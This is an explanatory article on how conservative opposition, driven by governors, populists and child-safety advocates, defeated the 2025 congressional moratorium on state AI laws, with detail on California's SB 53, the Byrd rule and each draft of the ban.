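# Right-populist support for AI regulation and the 2025 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws

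## Terms, factions and the link between AI safety and censorship

In the spring of 2025, Republican leaders in the US Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote a ten-year ban, the moratorium, into President Donald Trump's budget bill, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years. The House passed the ban, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Democrats uniformly opposed the moratorium, but Republicans had the votes to pass the bill without them, so a conservative revolt defeated the moratorium. The rebels included the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and 17 Republican governors, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

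The revolt seems odd because many conservatives had by then come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for censorship. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance opened a speech in Paris by saying that AI safety was not his subject. Four weeks before the Senate vote, the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing body and complained of censorship. Conservatives who shared this view might have welcomed a ban on state AI laws. Their revolt raised the question of whether people who fear that advanced AI could cause mass harm could find allies on the right. The answer depends largely on what conservatives were objecting to when they objected to "safety".

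### Catastrophic risk and content harm

"Safety" covers two different worries. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, such as help with building a biological weapon, an attack on critical infrastructure, or a system that escapes human control. Content harm comes from what an AI system says or shows, such as a sexual deepfake (a fake image or video of a real person), encouragement to self-harm, or a biased or false statement. Rules against content harm usually amount to speech policy, meaning government or company rules or pressure about what people and machines may say, show or generate. Rules against catastrophic risk don't have to involve speech policy.

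California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which the law identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it keeps outsiders from stealing an unreleased model. These large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death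 or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, and the state attorney general enforces them.

The legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

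- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not address bias, misinformation or privacy, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out. The distinction between safety rules and speech rules is not perfectly clean, since help with a weapon is, strictly speaking, something a model says. But the legislature excluded information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and what the law still covers is very far from an opinion.

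The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image once the victim complains. The act applies based on what the image shows, regardless of how powerful the AI model was. This is speech policy, and conservatives backed it, so the right's objection to "censorship" did not extend to every rule about content. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the act among the victories of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, and Woolf notes that Melania Trump endorsed it.

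Two more terms recur in the debate. Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject, with or without a federal rule in its place. The moratorium would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them. SB 53 does something similar at the state level, but with a replacement. It overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so that only the state's rule applies (Plural Policy, 2025). Separation means keeping speech policy out of catastrophic-risk policy, in both drafting and presentation. SB 53 is close to an example, although the Democrats in Sacramento did not write it to please the right.

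### How "safety" came to sound like censorship

The censorship backlash, the conservative reaction against content moderation, started over content on social media, not AI models. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee investigated contacts between President Joe Biden's White House and the large platforms. They concluded that officials had pushed companies into changing their moderation policies, and that the pressure had extended to true information, satire and even books, according to the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report*.

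The investor Marc Andreessen was early to extend the complaint about censorship to AI. In a June 2023 essay, described by Fortune (2023), he warned against letting the "thought police" suppress a technology he said was likely to become the control layer for everything. He treated worries about hate speech and AI doom as part of the same moral panic. By December 2024 he was calling AI a censorship machine "from Day One", and MRC Free Speech America (2024), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, reported his view that censors hid behind names like "trust and safety". In drier terms, the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) counted efforts to restrict AI products in the name of "safety, responsibility, or alignment" among the main threats to AI as a means of expression. "Alignment" is also the usual technical term for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, so the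 argument about speech now shared some of its vocabulary with the debate over catastrophic risk.

House Judiciary Republicans addressed AI directly in two 2024 reports, which subcommittee member Hageman recounts in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The February report accused the National Science Foundation of funding AI tools to censor online speech at scale, and the December report carried the phrase "Censorship's Next Frontier". Both reports concerned content. A Senate Commerce Committee paper went further, arguing that Congress had created CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to protect national security, that the agency had become a censor under Biden, and that members considering new AI agencies should take this as a warning. The grievance is still about content, but the conclusion applies to any new AI agency, including one that would only test models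 for help with bioweapons.

Biden's policy made AI safety easy to confuse with censorship. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. The government's new AI Safety Institute came out of the same effort. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) included the order in a list of 57 Biden "censorship initiatives" and described the institute's work as restricting the information that AI provides. It named Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, as one of the "key individuals," although his research field is keeping advanced AI under human control.

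Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a new one three days later, as GovCIO Media's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector* (2025) reported. In the new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for American dominance in the technology. His complaints were about content and growth. He offered no argument against testing for catastrophic risk, and used the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. The revocation still ended all of that order's provisions, including the reporting duty for powerful models.

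Vance's speech to the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 is harder to classify. The transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance 2025), contains at least three objections. Vance objected to European rules that make platforms police "so-called misinformation", and to American image generators that had drawn a black George Washington. He said that stopping a predator from reaching a child online was very different from preventing an adult from accessing an opinion the government dislikes, a distinction that explains the Take It Down Act. He also argued that heavy regulation would kill a young industry, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He made no separate argument about catastrophic risk, remarking only that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Sympathetic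 listeners treated these points as a single message. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting regulation that was both "speech-limiting" and precautionary.

The clearest evidence that officials could separate AI safety from censorship came on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed under the guise of national security. But he kept much of the catastrophic-risk work, directing the renamed center to test AI models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks through agreements with companies that remained voluntary. The named risks did not include loss of human control.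 MRC Free Speech America complained that the administration had "simply rebranded" a body it should have dismantled.

The backlash produced its own speech policy in July 2025, with Trump's order on "woke AI." At the signing, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Trump added that government should hesitate to regulate how models behave in the private market, so the rule applies only to contractors. The complaint is entirely about content, and nuclear apocalypse comes up only in an anecdote about a chatbot that thought misgendering someone was wrong even if it would prevent one.

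Some conservatives objected to more than the policing of opinion, so even a law like SB 53, which does not police it, could trouble them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the danger he saw was "Orwellian AI", systems that lie and rewrite history for whoever holds power, rather than the killer machines of *The Terminator* (The Western Journal, *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*). By November 2025 he was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*), and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Removing speech policy from a safety bill does not address that objection. The House Judiciary Republicans, by contrast, have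 kept their focus on content. In February 2026 they were accusing technology companies of censoring Americans to comply with European law (Lowe, 2026, *Big Tech Censors Speech to Comply With EU, House GOP Panel Says*).

### The factions on the right

Sacks and Andreessen belong to the tech right, the investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want AI built fast under few rules. State AI laws of any kind are an obstacle to them. Cruz was their main Senate ally on the moratorium, and the IAPP observed that his support for it separated him somewhat from Trump's base, which saw the ban as a ploy by the big technology companies.

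The populist right distrusts those companies and puts workers, families and nation before market freedom. Bannon and Hawley are its best-known voices on AI. They want a government able to restrain the industry, and Bannon opposed the moratorium because he thought nobody should leave "tech bros" unregulated for a decade. Woolf describes the same two camps also fighting over visas for foreign engineers, whom Silicon Valley wants to hire and the populists want to keep out.

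Social and religious conservatives base their case on child protection and theology. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counselor, wrote an open letter against the moratorium because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee speaks for a similar group in the US Senate. Such legislators mostly want protection from content harm. The theological objection is closer to concern about catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that nothing should supersede. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called the attempt to create something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Some believers do not go that far, including a group of ministers who wrote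 to the White House in May 2025 to ask that AI development speed up, but responsibly.

Defenders of states' rights care more about who passes an AI law than about what it contains. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote the letter that 16 other governors signed. In it, the governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up the states' power to protect their citizens. Greene also called the ban a violation of state rights. A few Republicans in Congress fit none of these groups. Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Todd Young of Indiana saw a pause in state laws as a way to give Congress time, or a push, to write federal ones.

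Fear of censorship could also be a reason to oppose the moratorium. The Media Research Center, which had classified the AI Safety Institute under censorship, wanted states to keep their power over AI for this reason. A week after the vote, *AI Race Continues* (2025), published on the center's site NewsBusters, objected that the ban would have kept states from protecting free speech against AI companies, as Texas and Florida had tried to do with laws against censorship. It argued that the five-year compromise was far worse, because the compromise would have blocked state laws against censorship while leaving in place those that encourage it.

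## What the moratorium would have done

Republicans rewrote the moratorium several times between May and the end of June 2025. The three most important versions were the ban that the House passed in May, the version that Senator Cruz tied to broadband grants in early June, and the compromise he struck with Senator Blackburn on 29 June. The sponsors did much of the rewriting to get a ban on state laws past a Senate rule that limits budget bills to budget matters.

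### Why the ban came attached to money

Most bills effectively need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise refuse to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so an ordinary bill overriding state AI laws would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Budget reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for bills that change spending or taxes, limits debate, so a bill can pass with a simple majority. With Vice President Vance available to break a tie, Republicans could lose three of their own senators and still pass the bill.

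Because reconciliation is convenient, lawmakers also use it for unrelated provisions. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained in 1985 that a single reconciliation bill held 122 items that didn't belong in it, and the Senate responded with what became the Byrd rule. The rule contains six tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), and the moratorium risked failing two of them. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, unless it is part of the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy. Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and a provision that fails is removed while the rest of the bill goes ahead. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes,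 the same number needed to end a filibuster.

A ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury nothing and raises no revenue, so its drafters had to present it as a necessary condition of some payment. Parliamentarians have tended to ask whether striking the condition would change how much money is paid out. A provision must also pass the "merely incidental" test. R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule’s “Merely Incidental” Test* explains that this test depends on whether the budgetary effect is large enough and closely enough related to the provision's purpose.

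### The House ban

The House passed its version on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The full text appears in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The definitions were very broad. An "automated decision system" included any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

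States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them during the ten-year moratorium. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether a state could punish a company after the ten years ended for what it had done during them.

The House made two main exceptions to the ban. States could enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, an exception the sponsors added shortly before passage. They could also keep laws that helped AI, for example by streamlining permits, and, apparently, general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing a comparable job. But the drafters joined the conditions for this second exception with "and". Under a literal reading, a consumer-protection law would have had to meet all of them, including having the removal of obstacles to AI as its primary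 purpose, which few such laws do. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* raised the possibility that courts would read the ban narrowly, as covering only laws aimed directly at AI, which might have spared consumer-protection laws.

The House version gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Representative Obernolte argued in committee that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of that spending. The argument was weak, because the department could buy new software whether or not Tennessee enforced its laws on voice cloning, and the states weren't receiving any of the money. But the Byrd rule applies only in the Senate, so the argument didn't have to hold up until the bill got there.

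### Cruz's broadband condition

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to supply a better link on 5 June. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces his text, which put the ban inside the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access to places without it. Cruz added $500 million to the fund and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. A state that enforced its AI laws could receive no more BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back what it had already awarded. Cruz kept the House's exception for "generally applicable" laws without its requirement of equal treatment, and he removed the exception for criminal penalties.

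The parliamentarian unexpectedly approved a revised version on 21 June. By then the sponsors were calling the ban a "temporary pause", though it would still have lasted ten years. Cruz's committee then insisted that the pause bound only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, while his critics read the text as putting the whole $42.45 billion at stake. Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the administration could rescind existing grants and restore them only to states that accepted the pause.

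The critics had a good textual argument. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Pause* (2025) showed that Cruz had attached the condition to all money under "this section", the section of federal law that created BEAD. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department runs the program, did little to reassure anyone when he said the bill would create "a single national standard" and end the chaos of 50 state laws, because an optional program could do that only if every state opted in.

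The parliamentarian reviewed the text again on 26 June, and Cruz's staff rewrote it the next day. A state would now risk its existing broadband money only if it accepted some of the new money, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The bargain was still strange, because an even split of $500 million would give each state about $10 million, and taking it could put a far larger grant at risk. The senators who wrote the condition wanted to rein in California and New York, but it would have pressed hardest on poorer and more rural states, which would have found it harder to refuse federal money. Obsolete compared Montana, whose BEAD allocation came to 22 percent of its state budget, with New York, where the figure was 0.3 percent.

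States might have faced lawsuits as well as the loss of funding. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the clause forbade states outright to enforce their laws. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If they did the same here, an AI company could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, even if the Commerce Department did nothing. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought that allowing such suits would also break the Byrd rule, since a third party's right to sue is not a condition of a grant.

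### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that gives people rights over imitations of their voice and likeness, which is important in a state with many musicians. She also wanted states to keep their child-protection laws. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Blackburn was not convinced, and had already privately proposed to him a shorter pause with exemptions.

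The agreement they reached on 29 June cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the $500 million. It also gave examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could still enforce: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

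That condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it burdens AI disproportionately, more or less by design. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, considered whether the burden test might apply only to the last item on the list, the common law made by judges, and thought it did not. A comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that the test applies to every item, and common-law doctrines, being old and general, are the laws least likely to single out AI.

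Supporters disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption, and predicted that states would stretch it to regulate AI under other names. That prediction may be fair, but it doesn't answer the critics' grammatical point. Blackburn accepted the critics' reading within a day and abandoned the deal.

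### Three state laws under each version

The table shows how each version of the moratorium would have affected three measures. The first is the ELVIS Act. The second is a Minnesota proposal to keep minors from using companion chatbots for recreation, which Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, listed among the bills at risk. The third is a frontier safety law like California's SB 53. California enacted SB 53 after the vote, but similar bills already existed. In June 2025, for example, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which set safety duties for developers of powerful models.

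| | House ban, May | Cruz's version, 5 June | Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ELVIS Act** (voice and likeness) | Probably falls, except for any part with a criminal penalty | Uncertain: survives only if it counts as "generally applicable" | In an exempt category, but probably fails the burden test |
| **Minnesota proposal** (children and chatbots) | Falls, except for any part with a criminal penalty | Falls | In an exempt category, but probably fails the burden test |
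| **Law like SB 53** (frontier safety) | Falls | Falls | Falls, with no exempt category to invoke |
| **States bound** | All | All, on a literal reading; the stated penalty is loss of BEAD money | Those that take the new money |

The ELVIS Act is the hardest case to judge. It protects a person's voice in recordings, whether real or simulated, so Tennessee could have argued that it was a general law. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists such laws as only "possibly" preempted. That argument would be weaker for the Minnesota proposal, which regulates only chatbots. It would not work for SB 53, because each version of the moratorium would have stopped states from imposing duties like the law's safety frameworks on AI models.

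The last row of the table matters more for SB 53 than for the other two laws. If the June rewrite worked as Cruz said, California could have turned down the new money and enforced its law anyway. Tennessee could have done the same to protect its musicians, but California had the least reason to take the deal because it had a large budget and was determined to regulate frontier models.

The exemptions Blackburn asked for were aimed at content harms and would have left catastrophic-risk laws blocked. Apart from the item on deceptive practices, every category on her list concerned what AI shows, says or imitates, or the safety of children online. Nothing on it concerned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The exemptions would probably have failed to protect even the laws she had in mind.

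The listed exemptions also covered only certain subjects. The compromise did not list election deepfakes, although Montana and Arizona, both with Republican-led legislatures, had civil laws against them. It also had no specific category for state laws forbidding AI companies to suppress conservative opinions, an omission NewsBusters complained about after the vote. People worried about catastrophic risk would have kept some legal options. Under the House version, a state could in principle have put criminal penalties in a frontier safety law and enforced them, since the exception for criminal penalties applied to any subject. Under the Senate versions, victims of a disaster could still have sued for negligence under the common law, ultimately subject to the burden test, but such lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing AI systems before a disaster happens.

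Frontier laws were also the ones that parts of the industry most wanted to stop. The trade group TechNet had asked the administration for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, wanted federal law to override state restrictions on "model development". Obsolete traces much of the push to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. The compromise shows that separating catastrophic risk from content, as a way to recruit the right, can also help opponents of regulation. For a day, Blackburn accepted a deal that offered something to children and artists but nothing to people worried about bioweapons, and better drafting might have kept her support.

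### The case for one national rule

The idea of a pause seems to have come from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. Cruz became its main supporter in the Senate. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, backed it from the White House. OpenAI, Meta and Google had asked the administration to override state AI laws in some form, although OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework.

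The moratorium's supporters argued mainly that complying with many different state laws would be costly. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and a company that offers one model nationwide might have to comply with dozens of laws at once. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute counted 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a patchwork of state rules would be "a real mess". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio argued to Fortune (2025) that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce for roughly this reason. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported a pause.

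Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, and Chilson produced none. Colorado's requirement that companies keep hiring data might seem to conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, but California makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. This is a good reply to the claim that state laws conflict, but a weaker one to the complaint about cost, because complying with 50 compatible laws still takes a lot of legal work.

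Obsolete adds that companies usually cope by following the strictest law everywhere, but this reply to one argument for the moratorium supports another. If a developer builds a single model to California's standard, California in effect regulates the model that people use in Montana, even though Montanans can't vote for California's legislators. Senator Steve Daines of Montana said he believed strongly in federalism but feared what California and New York were doing. For conservatives this was probably the best argument available, and it applies especially to frontier laws, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But the danger crosses state lines too, since an engineered virus released in California would not stay there. That is a reason for Congress to write a national safety rule, which the moratorium did not contain.

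Representative Laurel Lee of Florida said that large firms could afford to navigate 50 sets of rules and small innovators could not. That is a reasonable worry about a law like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use high-risk AI as well as those that build it. It applies much less to a frontier-model law like SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

Supporters also argued that the moratorium would help the United States compete with China. Cruz's committee called its fact sheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and R Street warned that state rules would hold American firms back. Opponents answered that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Chinese companies had switched off their chatbots' image recognition during the national college entrance exams that June, yet by some reports China had cut its lag behind the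 United States from years to months. Strict rules evidently don't prevent fast progress. Supporters could fairly respond that China's rules come mostly from one national government, and that they objected to having fifty sets of state rules.

Most of these arguments support replacing state laws with a federal law, but they give much less support to banning state laws without one. Congress replaced state rules with federal ones when it standardized food labels in 1990 and trucking rules in 1994. Thierer's learning period was supposed to give Congress time to do the same for AI, and Obernolte hoped that the moratorium would not need to run its full ten years. But the drafters set no deadline for a federal law and did not provide for the ban to end early if Congress failed to write one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the result "the worst of both worlds",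 because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, said in 2024 that companies had given the same warnings about a patchwork when they fought his state's 2018 privacy law, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a privacy law of its own. Obernolte himself told a technology conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing," but three months later he defended the moratorium.

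## How conservatives defeated the moratorium

State officials objected to the moratorium before most members of Congress had noticed it. In May, before the House vote, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress and called the ban "sweeping and wholly destructive", according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. The House still passed the moratorium by one vote.

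Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the two-page section and would have voted no if she had. She admitted that neither she nor her staff had read the whole text. But the Senate was rewriting the bill, so the House would have to vote again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries mostly about catastrophic risk, noted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that Greene threatened to oppose the entire bill if the ban was still there. In May, the bill would have failed if a single supporter had voted no instead.

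On the day of Greene's post, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the ban. Half were Republicans, and MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts the rest as 129 Democrats and one independent. South Carolina state representative Brandon Guffey led the Republican signers. The group warned of deepfake scams, discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs, and argued that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress.

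Many of these people had their own work to defend. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would take effect in 2026. Angela Paxton, the state senator who had backed the child-protection law, wrote to her US senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, asking them to remove the ban. Cornyn was already uneasy because he couldn't tell how the ban would affect the new Texas law.

By the last week of June, the revolt had reached the Senate. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the ban's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states at an online roundtable on 18 June. She then set out her objections in a letter to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, which Hawley also signed. Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast to strip the ban from the budget bill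 or, if that failed, to introduce a separate bill to repeal it. Paul said he would vote for an amendment if someone offered one.

An amendment to remove the ban needed only a simple majority. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and most seemed ready to vote for removal. If all 47 did, four Republicans would be enough to pass it.

The 17 Republican governors (2025) sent their letter on 27 June to Thune and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. The signers included the governors of both men's home states, South Dakota and Louisiana. Abbott did not sign, but 32 of the party's 53 senators represented states whose governors did, so most Republican senators would have had to go against their own governor to keep the ban.

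The governors defended particular state laws. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's office, lists three acts that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas signed that year: one on AI and intellectual property, one against using people's likenesses without consent, and one extending the state's law on child sexual abuse material to AI images. Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with an AI. The governors also complained that Congress was "burying" the ban in a huge bill without public debate. On China, they wrote that their states had already barred companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland and property near military bases, but that America should not sacrifice its people's health and safety to win an industrial contest.

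Seventeen Republican governors asked for "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness" in the same month that the Commerce Department took "safety" out of the name of its AI testing body. The governors evidently did not object to the word when it referred to laws they had signed.

### The "AI amnesty" campaign

While the governors lobbied the party's leadership, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis appealed to its voters. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". American conservatives mostly use "amnesty" as an insult for proposals to let illegal immigrants stay, so viewers could dislike the idea without knowing anything about preemption or broadband grants. The phrase also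 changed the subject from regulation, which Republicans usually oppose, to special treatment for companies they resent.

Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. By Davis's account, Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz were all pressing the president to support the ban. Davis's advice mattered because a public demand from Trump would probably have made the vote a test of loyalty, and Republican senators rarely defy him in such votes. It is hard to say how much Davis influenced Trump. Cruz claimed that Trump privately called the compromise with Blackburn "a terrific agreement". But when the Associated Press asked the White House for a comment from Sacks after the vote, the White House replied that Trump fully supported the bill the Senate had passed, which no longer contained the ban. Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, which gave him an obvious reason not to risk it over one section.

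The moratorium's supporters campaigned as well. Lutnick and Sacks endorsed it publicly, and the American Innovators Network, an industry group, lobbied Senate offices and emailed, called and texted the public. Some of Trump's own activists also supported it. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and the marketing chief of a startup called Uncensored AI, wrote that the moratorium would stop California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China".

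The Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, sided with the moratorium's opponents. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage told the Associated Press that everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but disagreed about how. Heritage's involvement made it harder to dismiss the revolt as the work of podcasters or of people who didn't care about the AI race with China.

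### The deal and its collapse

Blackburn's agreement with Cruz on 29 June nearly ended the revolt. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she hoped the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect minors from harm. Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill.

Her allies opposed the compromise almost immediately. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the "undue or disproportionate burden" test, which argued that the exemptions for children and artists might not work. On Monday, 30 June, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. A coalition of more than 130 organizations working on children's safety and consumer protection publicly opposed the deal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz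 AI Moratorium Amendment*. Bannon and Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office to try to change her mind. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to delete the whole provision.

Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. In a statement in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she thanked Cruz for trying but warned that the text could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that she then joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, on an amendment to remove the ban.

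People disagree about why Blackburn changed her mind. Bannon's circle credited his show, and Cruz blamed "outside interests". Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", which fits the explanation that the legal analysis persuaded her better than the explanation that the phone calls did. Both could easily be true, since the lawyers showed her that she had not got what she bargained for, and the callers made it clear that her own side would notice.

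Cruz did not concede immediately. "The night is young," he told the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz, who counted three likely Republican votes against the ban. Davis replied online that there were more than three and that the dam was breaking. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone realized there weren't enough votes to save the ban.

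The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a long session of amendment votes. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the session lasted 27 hours. The only instruction in Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment was to strike section 40012 of the bill, which also removed that section's $500 million for AI infrastructure.

### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

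Far fewer Republicans had opposed the moratorium than the margin suggests. Before it collapsed, probably four or five Republican senators were firmly against it. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson had opposed it in June, and Collins joined them on the last evening. Cornyn had doubts but had not committed. A few others may have been ready to defect, as Davis claimed, though he had a strong motive to say so.

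Cruz could lose the three Republicans Areas Munhoz counted, but no more. Three Republicans and 47 Democrats make 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie, so a fourth Republican would have beaten him. The outcome therefore depended on one or two senators. Of the 52 Republicans who voted for removal, Cruz among them, some 47 had played no visible part in the revolt.

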